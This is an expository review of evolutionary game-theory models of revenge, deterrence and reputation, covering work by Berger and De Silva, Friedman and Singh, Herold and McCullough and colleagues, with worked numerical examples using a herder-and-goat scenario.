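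In a population where half the owners fight and half yield, and challengers are split equally among takers, respecters and checkers, checkers average 0.8, respecters 0 and takers −0.5, so challengers begin switching to checking. Owners at first do better by yielding, because there are still too many takers. By the time one person in seven has reconsidered, checkers outnumber takers by 3 to 2, and from then on owners switch to fighting. Fighters rise from 43 percent to 90 percent of owners. Yielders are then so rare that finding them is no longer worth the 0.2 that checking takes off a challenger's payoff, and challengers who reconsider switch to respecting. Checkers and takers now decline at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 18 checkers to 1 taker and fighting remains the better choice. The population ends up with owners who would fight and challengers who leave their property alone.

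Berger and De Silva describe the checkers as a catalyst because they bring about deterrence and then disappear. They can return if yielders drift above 10 percent of owners, since checking then becomes worthwhile again. At 20 percent, a checker averages 0.2 and a taker −2, so checkers return rather than takers. Checkers take only from yielders, which pushes owners back towards fighting. Retaliators in the Hawk-Dove game had no such protection, because no strategy there could target Doves and leave Retaliators alone. The mixture of fighters and yielders can still drift, but Berger and De Silva show that the whole range of mixtures resists small invasions.

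Deterrence still fails if the population starts too close to one where every challenger takes and every owner yields. Suppose 10 percent of owners fight and 90 percent of challengers take, with the other challengers split between checking and respecting. Checking spreads at first, but fighters disappear faster than takers. Once fewer than one owner in fifteen fights, taking carries so little risk that checking isn't worthwhile, and deterrence fails. That threshold is a/c, where a is the payoff a challenger gives up to check and c is the payoff lost in a fight. When information is easier to get, a is smaller, and deterrence is lost from fewer starting points.

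Berger and De Silva suggest that informal property rights arose this way among people. Their model also has an unwelcome stable state, just as the Hawk-Dove game has a stable rule that latecomers win, but few populations would end up in it if gossip took little effort. The suggestion applies only to people, and they offer no historical evidence for it.

### Why more information can be worse

Berger and De Silva found that deterrence breaks down completely when challengers who check an owner's record know all of it rather than only his last act, even though one would expect the fuller record to make him less likely to yield.

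With a long record, a checker can estimate how often the owner fights, and the sensible rule is to take from anyone who fights less than 40 percent of the time and to respect everyone else. Suppose 60 percent of challengers are checkers, 20 percent take regardless and 20 percent respect regardless. Here is what owners average under the two kinds of information:

| How often the owner fights | Checkers see the last act | Checkers know the whole record |
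|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 percent of the time | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If checkers see only the last act, they start taking from an owner who fights 40 percent of the time whenever he yields to a taker, and they continue until he fights again. If they know his whole record, they leave him alone, and he still avoids most fights with takers. So when the whole record is known, owners settle on fighting 40 percent of the time, the lowest rate that keeps checkers away.

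Once all owners fight 40 percent of the time, checking has no point. Berger and De Silva attribute the breakdown to this loss of variety: checkers decline, respecters replace them, and yielders return because fighting no longer benefits an owner. The checkers don't come back to restore order, as they do in the simpler version, because a taker breaks even on average against an owner who fights exactly 40 percent of the time. Avoiding such owners therefore gains a checker nothing. If a tenth of the owners yield and the rest fight at 40 percent, a taker averages 0.2 and a checker 0, so unconditional takers spread instead and the population shifts to taking and yielding. The other owners would have to fight more than 44 percent of the time before checkers did better than takers.

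So the collapse happens only if owners can fine-tune how often they fight and checkers can measure it. If owners could only fight always or never, a single act would show which they did, and a longer record would add no information.

Berger and De Silva call the outcome a social dilemma, because each challenger wants better information but anarchy follows when all of them have it. In the goat example, though, people who are owners as often as challengers do as well on average as they would if everyone respected ownership. When a thief takes a goat worth 2 and the owner yields, the thief gains what the owner loses. People are worse off overall only if the victim loses more than the offender gains, or if owners stop raising goats they can't keep.

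### What the simulations add

The results so far assume an infinite population of people who know exactly what everyone else is doing and never make mistakes. Berger and De Silva therefore also simulated 10,000 agents who each watched a hundred friends and occasionally copied the strategy whose users were richest. Agents sometimes misread a reputation, did the wrong thing or tried a strategy at random. The payoffs were half those used above, so the critical fighting rate was still 0.4.

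When checkers saw only the last act, about 70 percent of challengers came to respect without looking and about 20 percent kept checking. Checkers survived in this case, presumably because errors and experiments kept producing a few yielders. Challengers took little, and because owners rarely had to react, selection on owners was weak and their probabilities of fighting varied widely. Deterrence depended on fights doing enough harm, and takers and yielders prevailed when they did little.

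With these agents, Berger and De Silva could also test memory lengths between one past act and a full record. Owners' average payoff fell steadily as checkers saw more acts, then dropped suddenly past a critical number as deterrence broke down. In one run where checkers saw 35 past acts, the population went through the whole sequence, with owners crowding towards 40 percent, checkers giving way to respecters, yielders returning and takers moving in. The benefit of a short memory therefore doesn't depend on perfect calculation, at least with payoffs like these.

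### Reputation as a pretence

Economists had come across the problem earlier, in the case of a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. Each competitor gains if the chain gives way and loses if it starts a price war. In 1978 Reinhard Selten pointed out that the chain can't deter anybody if the number of towns is fixed and everyone reasons perfectly. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. The competitor in the town before knows this, so a price war there wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten thought this absurd, since a real competitor who had watched several price wars would surely hesitate.

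Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by adding a little doubt about what type of chain the competitors face. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is of a type that always fights, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary. If each competitor has the challenger's payoffs, gaining 2 when the chain gives way and losing 3 when it fights, the last one stays out only if he puts the chance of a true fighter above 40 percent. The threshold for the one before is 40 percent of that, or 16 percent, and it shrinks by the same factor for each town further back, provided that keeping one competitor out is worth more to the chain than one price war costs. A suspicion of 1 percent is therefore enough to keep out everyone except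 perhaps the last five.

The ordinary chain is only pretending, and good information exposes it. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, added public news about the chain's true type after every town. If the news reveals only a little, the chain still deters nearly everyone when the future is long enough. If the news is informative enough and price wars cost enough, deterrence stays incomplete however long the future and however patient the chain. More information hurts the defender here too, but for a different reason. Competitors get the news for free, so they don't lose interest in it, and it gradually erodes the chain's false reputation.

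### When reputation is free

Several models of punishment among people give much more favourable results. Dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind (2011), in *The evolution of punishment through reputation*, showed that punishing people who refuse to help can benefit the punisher overall if it makes others more likely to help the punisher later. The result held in simulations with up to 40 strategies, some of which also punished cooperators. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, objected that the mathematical analysis left out punishment of cooperators and let individuals judge others only by their most recent action.

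In Hilbe and Traulsen's game, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 4. The recipient can then give up 1 to take 3 from the donor. Recipients may punish donors who refuse to help, donors who help, all donors or none. With probability λ, the donor knows which type of recipient he faces, from experience, observation or gossip, and getting this information doesn't reduce his payoff.

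Consider donors who refuse help unless they know that the recipient punishes refusal. A recipient who does so gets 4 from the share λ who know about him, and pays 1 to punish each of the others, so he averages 4λ − (1 − λ). A recipient who never punishes gets 0. Punishing refusals is therefore the better strategy when

λ > 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2,

or in general when λ exceeds the cost of punishing divided by that cost plus the benefit of help. At 30 percent the punisher averages 0.5, and at 10 percent he averages −0.5. The size of the fine hardly matters as long as it exceeds what helping costs the donor. Even if every donor hits back, so that punishing costs the recipient 3 instead of 1, the formula only raises the threshold to 43 percent.

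Simulated populations of 80 behaved accordingly. Without information, donors refused to give and hardly anyone punished them. With λ at 30 percent, punishment of refusals spread almost at once, and cooperation followed.

In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, a punisher gains nothing from the donor he punishes, only from donors who have heard about him. They therefore describe the punishment as a signal to bystanders and call it selfish in the long run. *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (Dos Santos et al., 2013) reports the same pattern in a helping game with real players, where punishers recovered their costs because others helped them more often.

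These results depend on donors learning about recipients without any effort. Donors in Hilbe and Traulsen's model still know 30 percent of recipients' types when all the recipients are alike and the knowledge is useless, so there are always some donors who know who punishes. Berger and De Silva add that recipients in such models either always punish or never do, so a donor can predict a recipient's response exactly from one observation. They quote Fowler and Christakis's complaint that reputations learned this easily are "hard to justify". Effortless knowledge isn't absurd in a village where everyone sees everything, but the models don't explain why people would go on watching.

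A more ambitious result rests on the same assumption. Dos Santos and Wedekind (2015), in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, simulated groups whose members could pay into a shared pot and then fine those who hadn't, with everyone's last act public. Reputations for punishing sustained cooperation in larger groups, and despite more forgetting, than reputations for generosity did. This is because a single known punisher can change a freeloader's best choice. Suppose paying in costs him 0.6 after his own share comes back, and the fine would be 3. If he knows that someone in the group punishes, he does 2.4 better by paying in. If he knows only that someone contributes, he does 0.6 better by freeloading.

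Cooperation in these simulations could still collapse, and the collapse began much as it did in Berger and De Silva's model. People who cooperated without checking reputations replaced those who checked them, then people who didn't punish replaced the punishers, and then freeloaders spread.

A reputation for retaliation or for good deeds can hold a group together, but *Culture Clash* shows how the two can cause trouble between groups. In its model, when people who track retaliation meet people who track good deeds, widespread conflict can follow, because each side judges the other by a standard the other doesn't follow. Consistent with this, differences between cultures in how much they value retaliation predict discrimination against immigrants and conflict between ethnic groups.

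Punishers can also spread the news themselves. In *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020), they can give up some of their payoff to advertise each punishment, and wary defectors cooperate with anyone they have seen advertise. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, an exploited cooperator loses 1, and punishing and advertising each take 1 from the punisher. A punisher who advertises and meets sixty wary defectors loses 3 on the first and gains 1 from each of the others, for a total of 56. Without advertising, he loses 2 every time, or 120 altogether. Advertising has no effect on other defectors, so punishers do well only if enough defectors are wary. The model assumes that wary defectors get the news without giving anything up and always believe it, so it avoids the difficulty that Berger and De Silva began with.

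### When unprovoked harm also deters

If onlookers avoid people who hurt others, they may do so whatever the reason for the harm. Johnstone and Bshary (2004) showed in *Evolution of spite through indirect reciprocity* that spite, meaning behaviour that harms both the actor and the target, can persist if observers are less likely to attack spiteful individuals. Earlier theory had suggested that spite was unlikely to last.

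Berger and De Silva's game can illustrate how this might work. Suppose 60 percent of challengers check the owner's reputation, 5 percent always take the goat, and a fight makes an owner look tough whoever started it. An owner with a weak reputation who never defends his goat could pick one fight with a passer-by and lose 3. Checkers would then leave him alone until he yielded to a taker, on average twenty encounters later. He would otherwise have lost an average of 1.2 per encounter to checkers, so the fight would prevent a loss of 24.

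By contrast, Hilbe and Traulsen found that spite died out quickly with or without reputation. Donors in their model decide whether to help a recipient, and some know whether that recipient punishes only those who refuse or punishes everyone. Helping someone who will punish you anyway gains you nothing, so spiteful recipients lose something with every punishment and get no help from the donors who know about them. Spite took hold only in small, anonymous populations where punishers lost little by punishing. Hilbe and Traulsen point out that many laboratory experiments have these same conditions and may make people look more spiteful than they are.

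Whether reputation rewards spite depends on what onlookers can see and what they are deciding. Someone deciding whether to rob a man needs to know only that he is dangerous, while a neighbour deciding whether to help him needs to know what provokes him. *Marginal Reputation (2024)* deals with potential attackers who know when a defender has fought but not whether he was attacked first, as is probably common among people who rely on gossip. Someone who only fights back may then get no more protection than a bully.

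## Why selection might favour a drive over a calculation

A herder could earn a reputation for hitting back without losing his temper. After each theft, he could work out whether beating the thief would lose him fewer goats than news of the beating would save, and retaliate only if so.

But thieves who know him can make the same calculation. They can rob him when nobody is around to carry the news, or just before they leave the district for good, because he will then decide that a chase isn't worth it. The chain store that gives way in the last town has the same weakness. A herder who flies into a rage and chases every thief avoids this problem. Suppose ten strangers pass through in his lifetime, each with one chance to take a goat worth 2. If the herder chases a thief and beats him, the herder loses another 3 and the thief loses 4. If every stranger knows how the herder will react, all ten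 rob the calculating herder, who ends up at −20. Nobody robs the furious one, who ends up at 0 without having chased anyone.

Robert Frank's (1988) view that anger commits people in advance rests on this advantage, and another economist, Jack Hirshleifer (1987), made a similar argument. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, restate the commitment argument by distinguishing the act of revenge from the disposition to take it. The act lowers fitness, but the disposition can raise it, because other people, acting in their own interest, then behave differently.

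Their main example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 4 euros, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, since that is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers no more. But if the responder would rather leave with nothing than take less than 2 euros, and the proposer knows it, the proposer does best by offering 2. This works even if the players never meet again.

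The responder's gain here is the proposer's loss, so commitment can evolve without benefiting the group. Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment explains anger and vengefulness as well as honesty. They also point out that it is a disadvantage when proposers can choose whom to play with, because they will prefer responders who seldom refuse. A herder's readiness to retaliate may keep away traders as well as thieves.

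### Being seen to be vengeful

The furious herder did well because every stranger knew about his temper. Each stranger who doesn't know takes a goat and gets a beating, and the herder loses 5. With four such strangers out of ten he loses 20, which makes him no better off than the man who calculates, and with five he is worse off.

Fakers are a bigger problem. A third herder might shout and wave a stick just as convincingly but stay at home after a theft. If four strangers in ten rob him anyway, he loses only 8. Fakers would therefore spread at the expense of real avengers, and as they spread, strangers would have less and less reason to believe anyone's rage. The argument of Hirshleifer and Frank works only if a vengeful disposition is both visible and hard to fake.

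Akdeniz and van Veelen concede the point, but suggest setting it aside and looking first at how people behave. People in experiments refuse unfair offers and chimpanzees do not, so we have apparently evolved some way to commit ourselves. They doubt that players are just confusing a single game with their everyday dealings, because experiments show that people distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't. Refusals are good evidence that people will give up money to get even, but weaker evidence that this taste evolved because others could see it. Supporting that claim requires at least a model in which the taste survives when others see it imperfectly.

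### A taste for vengeance

Friedman and Singh (2009) built such a model in *Equilibrium vengeance*. One player, the truster, can either decline to deal with a partner, which leaves both with 0, or trust him. If the partner cooperates, both get 1. If the partner cheats, he gets 2 and the truster gets −1. A cheated truster can then reduce the partner's payoff by any amount h, but loses c times h himself.

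Friedman and Singh give the truster a taste for revenge by separating what he wants, his utility U, from his material payoff y:

U = y + v ln h if the partner cheated, and U = y otherwise.

The number v measures how vengeful he is. The logarithm means that his satisfaction rises with the harm he does, but each further unit of harm adds less. Only y counts towards fitness.

Once cheated, he picks the harm that makes −1 − ch + v ln h as large as possible. He goes on adding harm until the satisfaction from a little more, v/h, has fallen to its cost, c, so he chooses

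h = v/c

and gives up ch = v to do it. Suppose c is 0.5 and v is 2. A harm of 1 would leave his utility at −1.5 and a harm of 8 at about −0.8, while a harm of 4 brings it up to −0.2. He therefore takes 4 from the cheat and gives up 2 himself. In fitness terms he ends at −3 and the cheat at −2.

A partner who foresees this compares 2 − v/c from cheating with 1 from cooperating, and cooperates if v is greater than c. A truster who is only slightly vengeful does worse than one who is not vengeful at all. With v at 0.4, he would take 0.8 from a cheat. His partner would still cheat, because cheating would leave him with 1.2, and the truster would end at −1.4 instead of −1.

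Friedman and Singh then add two kinds of error. People sometimes do the opposite of what they intend, as when a partner who means to cooperate oversleeps. They also misjudge how vengeful others are. Fitness now has two peaks, one at no vengefulness and one at some level above c. Being more vengeful than that doesn't help, because the truster gives up more every time a partner lets him down by mistake. The population therefore ends up with two kinds of truster, vengeful and unvengeful.

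In an earlier version of *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2006) worked through a case with the values of c and v above, where people act against their intentions 5 percent of the time and misjudge a truster's type 10 percent of the time.

| Vengeful share of trusters | Typical behaviour | Vengeful truster averages | Unvengeful truster averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Only vengeful people trust, and partners cooperate only with those who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
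| 90 percent | Everyone trusts, and partners cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

Vengeful people increase when they are rare and decrease when they are very common, and the balance is at 75 percent. At that point, a quarter of the people who look unvengeful are vengeful people whom the partner has misjudged. Cheating someone who looks unvengeful brings 2 three times in four and −2 otherwise. The average is 1, the same as for cooperating, so partners may sometimes cheat such people. If they do so about 8 percent of the time, both kinds of truster average 0.73 and neither spreads at the other's expense, so vengeful people persist alongside a peaceful minority that benefits from their vengeance.

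The population can also get stuck with no vengeance and no trust. If fewer than 3.6 percent of trusters are vengeful, most of those who look vengeful are actually peaceful, so partners do best to cheat everyone. Nobody then trusts on purpose, and the few avengers only lose by punishing people they trusted by accident. This state is possible whatever the losses and error rates. The trusting state is possible only if people fail to act as they intend no more than about 23 percent of the time when they judge vengefulness fairly well, or about 13 percent when they judge it badly.

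If a little vengeance is worse than none, a population needs some way to get from none to enough. Friedman and Singh suggest that vengefulness started in small groups, where even a mild form can raise fitness because people meet repeatedly, and later became useful in larger groups. They think natural selection supplied the capacity for anger but culture did most of the adjusting, with family moral codes teaching people how strongly to react to a breach of trust. Competition between groups may also have helped the trusting state to spread. These are only suggestions, as the model itself doesn't include groups or norms.

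The model also does not remove the fakers. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that resembles the Monarch. In the numerical example, a truster who looked as vengeful as the real avengers but never punished anyone would average 0.84, compared with 0.73 for everyone else. They had earlier sketched a solution involving small groups, but they regard the problem as unsolved in large populations. They show that vengeance can survive when others judge it imperfectly, as long as peaceful people cannot imitate it.

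### Punishers who take over or vanish

In *Carrot or Stick*, Herold (2010) models people who live for a time in small groups that form at random. Later the groups dissolve and new ones form. Members don't know who will retaliate, but they learn how common retaliation is in their group and adjust to it. Biologists call this a haystack model, after Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend a summer in separate haystacks and mix when the farmer clears them.

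The goat payoffs can illustrate this with groups of five herders and five would-be thieves who meet in random pairs. Stealing gains a thief 2 and a beating takes 4 from him, so he loses on average by stealing if at least three of the five herders punish. A herder's own temperament affects his payoff in two cases. If exactly two of the other four herders punish, he can stop the thefts by being the third, which saves him 2 per meeting. If fewer than two of them punish, the thefts continue whatever he does, and he loses another 3 each time he punishes.

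When 30 percent of herders are punishers, a herder is in the useful position in 26 percent of groups and in the hopeless one in 65 percent, so punishing loses him an average of 1.4 per meeting. When 60 percent are punishers, the figures are 35 and 18 percent, and punishing gains him 0.15. Punishers die out if they make up less than about 55 percent of herders and keep increasing if they make up more, because the more common they are, the less often they have to punish anyone.

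Herold found this general pattern, in which punishers either take over the whole population or disappear. In Friedman and Singh's model, vengeful people coexist with peaceful ones because partners keep cheating the vengeful by mistake. In Herold's basic model nobody makes mistakes, so once the thefts have stopped, being willing to punish is no longer a disadvantage.

Herold also considered people who reward good treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off. Unlike punishers, they lose almost nothing while hardly anyone treats others well, but lose a lot once most people do. Rewarders can therefore invade a selfish population but can't take it over. Their arrival makes some groups cooperative, and punishers do well in those groups because they seldom have to act. Punishers can then pass the dividing line they could not cross by themselves, and replace both the rewarders and the selfish.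 Like the checkers in Berger and De Silva's model, rewarders make deterrence possible and then disappear.

Looking fierce without punishing gains a herder nothing in these groups, because thieves respond only to how many beatings the group hands out. A peaceful herder in a group full of punishers does better than the punishers whenever they have to punish. Punishers succeed because their own presence means they are more often in well-defended groups. The result therefore needs groups small enough for one person to make a difference, and thieves who adjust to a new group much faster than temperaments evolve. Herold showed that thieves can adjust without knowing the group's make-up, by repeating whatever has worked best for them.

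### Learning thieves and stubborn victims

*Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) examines when selection favours learning and when it favours a fixed response. It models a game between a thief and a victim, who can retaliate but loses something by doing so. Each gains something from being able to learn, because opponents differ. A thief who learns can keep robbing people who never punish and leave the others alone, and a victim who learns can stop punishing a thief who takes no notice. But learning is also risky in a contest, because an opponent who holds out can teach you to give in.

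Suppose the same thief and victim meet ten times, with the payoffs of the goat example. A stubborn player never gives up. A learner gives up after one bad experience, unless the opponent is also a learner and gives up first. When two learners meet, assume the victim is the one who gives up in three cases out of four. This is plausible because a thief who gets away with it has the goat at once, while a victim who retaliates loses 3 at once and gains only by avoiding a later theft, which is hard to learn from.

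| Total over ten meetings | Stubborn victim | Learning victim |
|---|---|---|
| Learning thief | Thief −2, victim −5 | Thief 11.5, victim −18.5 |
| Stubborn thief | Thief −20, victim −50 | Thief 16, victim −23 |

When victims and thieves all start as learners, a victim who becomes stubborn improves from −18.5 to −5, a gain of 13.5, while a thief who becomes stubborn gains only 4.5. Selection therefore favours stubbornness more strongly in victims. Once most victims are stubborn, a thief does far better to learn (−2) than to persist (−20). In turn, thieves who learn make stubborn punishment worthwhile, so each trait sustains the other.

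The opposite arrangement is just as stable once it exists. If thieves never give up, victims do better by learning to tolerate theft, and if victims tolerate it, thieves do best by being stubborn. Which arrangement evolves depends on who tends to learn faster. If the learning thief gave up first three times in four, the gains from stubbornness would be 13.5 for thieves and 4.5 for victims, and stubborn theft would be the more likely result. Morris and colleagues also concluded, from an evolutionary analysis and simulations, that the outcome depends on the dynamics of learning in the game.

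They built on an earlier simulation, *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), whose agents used Q-learning. In this standard method, an agent estimates how rewarding each action is and updates the estimate after every result. Agents reproduced according to the rewards they actually obtained but learned from the rewards they felt. The rule that turned actual rewards into felt ones was inherited and could evolve.

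This lets us define a drive exactly. If a victim loses 3 by punishing a thief but the act feels as good as gaining 4, each punishment registers as +1 and the victim will never learn to stop. If it feels as good as gaining only 2, each punishment registers as −1 and the habit fades. MacGlashan and colleagues found that agents typically evolved a taste for punishing thieves that was too strong to unlearn, but only a weak reluctance to steal. If that reluctance makes a theft worth 2 feel like +1, a thief will still learn after a few tries that some people are safe to rob, and thieves in the simulation did exploit victims who didn't punish.

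MacGlashan and colleagues then had people play and saw the same pattern, with participants flexible about stealing but resolute about punishing. Morris and colleagues also combined their simulations with an experiment on people. These experiments support the claim that people find it harder to give up punishing than stealing. They are less informative about why, because adults have already learned about thieves from experience, and a rigid habit can come from upbringing as well as from genes.

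The game is also relevant to the problem of fakers. A thief who meets the same victim many times doesn't have to read the victim's face, because he can learn by stealing whether the victim is stubborn. A victim who only pretends to be stubborn has to keep punishing to maintain the pretence, and one who stops is a learner. But this protects avengers only against people they will meet again, whereas Friedman and Singh were trying to explain vengeance between people who meet once.

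### Fights the avenger cannot win

A stubborn avenger does badly against an opponent he cannot deter. In the table above, a stubborn victim facing a stubborn thief ends at −50, more than twice the loss of a victim who learns to put up with the thefts. A calculating victim would see after a theft or two that punishment wasn't working, and would stop.

This defeats the argument only if such opponents are common enough. Suppose a share z of thieves are stubborn and the rest learn. A stubborn victim then averages −5 − 45z and a learning victim −18.5 − 4.5z, and the two are equal when z is one third. If fewer than one thief in three is stubborn, stubbornness is still the better trait for a victim, even though it loses heavily against stubborn thieves. That limit is fairly generous, but it falls as fights become more dangerous. If each act of punishment lost the victim 8 instead of 3, it would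 be about one thief in six.

The weak have a further problem, because taking revenge hurts them more than it hurts the cheat. In Friedman and Singh's model, a truster who loses 0.5 for every 1 he inflicts deters cheats if he is willing to lose more than 0.5. A weaker truster, who loses 2 for every 1 he inflicts, has to be willing to lose more than 2. Friedman and Singh found that vengeance can still survive among such people, but under narrower conditions. When people judge one another's tempers well, a moderate temper is enough to stand out, so selection settles on a level of vengefulness too low to deter anyone. Avengers are fierce enough to deter cheats only when people judge tempers badly, because they then have to be that fierce to be recognised.

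The objection is strongest against a drive that responds only to the offence. A revenge drive could instead respond to the opponent's size as well, much as many animals yield to stronger rivals, while still ignoring whether a particular act of revenge will do more good than harm. A herder with this temperament would chase a thief his own size even when he stood to lose more than he gained, but he would let an armed gang go. He would lose some goats to gangs but avoid the most damaging fights. Ordinary thieves would have as much reason to fear him as before, though they would also have a new reason to look stronger than they are.

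## What the human revenge drive is for, and how this has been tested

A herder's temper protects his goats only if it changes what other people do. In the models so far, it does this by making theft dangerous. McCullough and colleagues think human revenge evolved for a more general purpose, to change how much weight other people give the avenger's welfare when they decide how to treat him.

### How much the thief cares

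The welfare tradeoff ratio, a concept from the psychologist John Tooby and his collaborators, measures how much weight one individual gives another's welfare relative to its own. Someone with a ratio of one half counts another person's loss at half its size, so he will take 1 for himself even if the other person loses up to 2. At a ratio of 1, he counts the other's losses like his own. At zero he ignores them, and below zero he will make sacrifices to harm the other person, as people do with enemies.

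Suppose a hungry traveller could kill a herder's milk goat for a meal. The meal is worth 1 to him, and the goat is worth 3 to the herder. If the traveller's ratio is one half, he counts the herder's loss as 1.5 and leaves the goat alone. If it is a quarter, he counts the loss as 0.75 and kills it. A herder who finds the goat dead can infer that the traveller's ratio was below one third. He could infer much less if the traveller had been starving and the meal was worth 5 to him, because even someone who cared about the herder as much as about himself would have killed the goat.

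McCullough and colleagues argue that people expect a certain ratio from a friend, a father, a rival or a stranger, and adjust that expectation as they learn more about the person. They become vengeful when a harm implies a lower ratio than they expected. Parents put up with tantrums because they don't expect a small child to care much about their convenience, and people don't attack strangers for not handing over their wallets. The harm also has to be intentional, since an accident reveals nothing about how much the other person cares.

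McCullough and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regard for another person's welfare. A mother's regard for her baby is intrinsic. She looks after it whether or not it will ever know, because its welfare affects her own fitness. Regard is monitored when it lasts only while the other person might find out how they are being treated, as when an office worker is polite to a colleague he fears but runs him down in private. McCullough and colleagues think revenge raises monitored regard. For example, a beating may make someone more careful around the person who beat him, though it won't make him fonder of that person.

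For that to happen, the traveller has to draw the right lesson. He has to notice how much he gained from the goat and how much he lost in the beating, and see that one led to the other. He must then conclude that the herder would do it again, guess what else would provoke him, such as stealing grain, and remember how carefully to treat him. If the beating takes 1.5 from the traveller, it outweighs the meal. But if he thinks the herder would beat him only half the time, he still expects to gain 0.25 from the next goat. Onlookers must also judge whether what they are planning resembles what the traveller did.

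The threat of retaliation restrains people. McCullough and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which an experimenter's collaborator harshly criticised essays by male students. A day later the students could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. Those who expected to change places with him afterwards chose weaker ones. People in the ultimatum game offer about 40 percent of the money, but only about 28 percent in a version where the other player can't refuse. In five laboratory studies that Linda Molm analysed, pairs of people dealt with each other 250 times. Pairs rewarded each other more often if they punished in response to bad treatment, and less often if they punished regardless of what the partner had done.

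These results fit the welfare tradeoff account, but they would also fit any theory in which people fear retaliation, and none of these experimenters measured a welfare tradeoff ratio.

### Punishing for the good of the group

The main rival account is that people punish because punishment keeps groups cooperating. It draws on Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment on punishing freeloaders, in which group membership changed after every round.

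Suppose four players each have 20, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they pay into a pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who pays in his 20 gets 8 back, and so does each of the other three. A freeloader is therefore 12 better off than if he had paid in. If another player gives up 4 to take 12 from him, the freeloader has gained nothing by keeping his money and may pay in next time. He will be in a different group by then, so if he does pay in his 20, three strangers receive 24 between them, while the player who fined him is 4 worse off.

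Fehr and Gächter studied what they called altruistic punishment, and found that players contributed more when it was possible. Some theorists suggest that groups whose members punished freeloaders did better than other groups, so the habit spread even though it put the individual punisher at a disadvantage.

McCullough and colleagues interpret the punishment in the same experiment as revenge. The freeloader has harmed the person who fines him, and people say they would feel angry at freeloaders, as they normally do at someone who has exploited them. If players were punishing to benefit later groups, they should stop in the last round, when there are no later groups, but several experimenters found that they carry on.

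People are also much less interested in punishing freeloaders who exploit others. In a 2012 experiment by Carpenter and Matthews, 90 percent of players never punished anyone in another group. On average, players spent about ten cents on punishing outsiders and seven times as much on punishing freeloaders in their own group. This counts against the group account but doesn't refute it, because the people who benefit from cooperation are mostly members of the same group. The evidence is also mixed, since in an earlier repeated game run by Carpenter and Matthews, players punished almost as heavily on behalf of others as on their own behalf.

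### Whether one-off games set off the drive by mistake

If revenge evolved to change how the offender behaves next time, it is odd that people also take revenge on someone they won't meet again. McCullough and colleagues explain this in the same way as the aggressive driver's anger, as the product of a system that evolved for repeated meetings.

They concede that a supporter of the group account could say the same, since a concern for the group may also have evolved where there was no last round. Last-round punishment is therefore evidence that people aren't thinking about the future when they punish, but it doesn't show which kind of past benefit led them to punish.

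The economist Herbert Gintis raised three objections in a commentary published with the article. First, people easily tell when their reputation is at stake, and they cooperate much more when it is. If that ability evolved, our ancestors must often have been in situations where reputation didn't matter. Second, people can act in secret even in small bands, and modern hunter-gatherers sometimes hide a kill to avoid sharing it. Third, he thinks prehistoric people moved between groups too much to have spent their lives among the same companions. He suggests instead that people absorb their group's norms and seek revenge against those who have morally wronged them or others.

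An indiscriminate drive could still have evolved if our ancestors found it hard to tell which offenders they would meet again. One chase after the neighbour who steals a goat every season lost the herder 3 and saved goats worth 18. A herder who can't tell such neighbours from thieves who will never return does better to chase every thief than none, as long as more than one in six is a neighbour. The psychologist Pat Barclay argued more generally in another commentary that selection should bias revenge towards the less damaging mistake. But Gintis claims that people can tell the difference, and if so, chasing a thief who has gone for good is a pure loss.

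In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) answer that people can know something without the drive responding to it. Men can feel attracted to women they know are using contraception, but nobody concludes from this that sexual desire didn't evolve for reproduction. Desire responds to appearance, which was a good guide to fertility in the past. In the same way, seeing someone behave badly may outweigh an experimenter's assurance that you will never meet the offender. In a small community, even a stranger passing through was someone you might see again, and letting an offence go could look like fear.

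This is a reasonable defence, but it can explain almost any result. If people punish in a one-off game, the drive was triggered by mistake, and if they don't, they recognised that the game was one-off. To test the idea, researchers have to predict which features of a situation should provoke people and which should not.

### Simpler explanations

Several critics think McCullough and colleagues' explanation is more elaborate than the facts require. Wiegman objects that most animals that retaliate can't judge intentions. The primate researchers Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner add that macaques retaliate much as people do, and sometimes attack the relatives of whoever attacked them. They suggest that animals keep track of how others treat them through their emotions. A monkey that one companion often grooms and another often bites will come to feel differently about the two, without counting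 or predicting anything.

McCullough and colleagues can accept much of this. In their account, people don't calculate fitness but react to things that used to affect it, such as injury and lost property, and anger motivates them to take revenge. But the account can't easily do without the judgment of intention, because without it a victim can't infer anything about the offender's welfare tradeoff ratio from a harm. Deterrence in general doesn't depend on that judgment. A monkey that bites whoever bit it gives the other monkey a reason to keep away, whether or not the first bite was intended. So Wiegman's objection does little to weaken the idea that retaliation deters, but it limits the welfare tradeoff version to species that can judge intentions.

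Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett propose a general habit of reciprocity, in which people return good for good and harm for harm. This would explain both revenge and the repayment of favours, whereas a separate revenge system would explain only revenge. They say the best evidence for a separate system would be people who had lost one ability and kept the other, such as someone with a brain injury who could still return favours but not retaliate. McCullough and colleagues don't offer such cases. They even argue that winning a benefit and avoiding a harm are equivalent under natural selection, which makes a single system seem more plausible.

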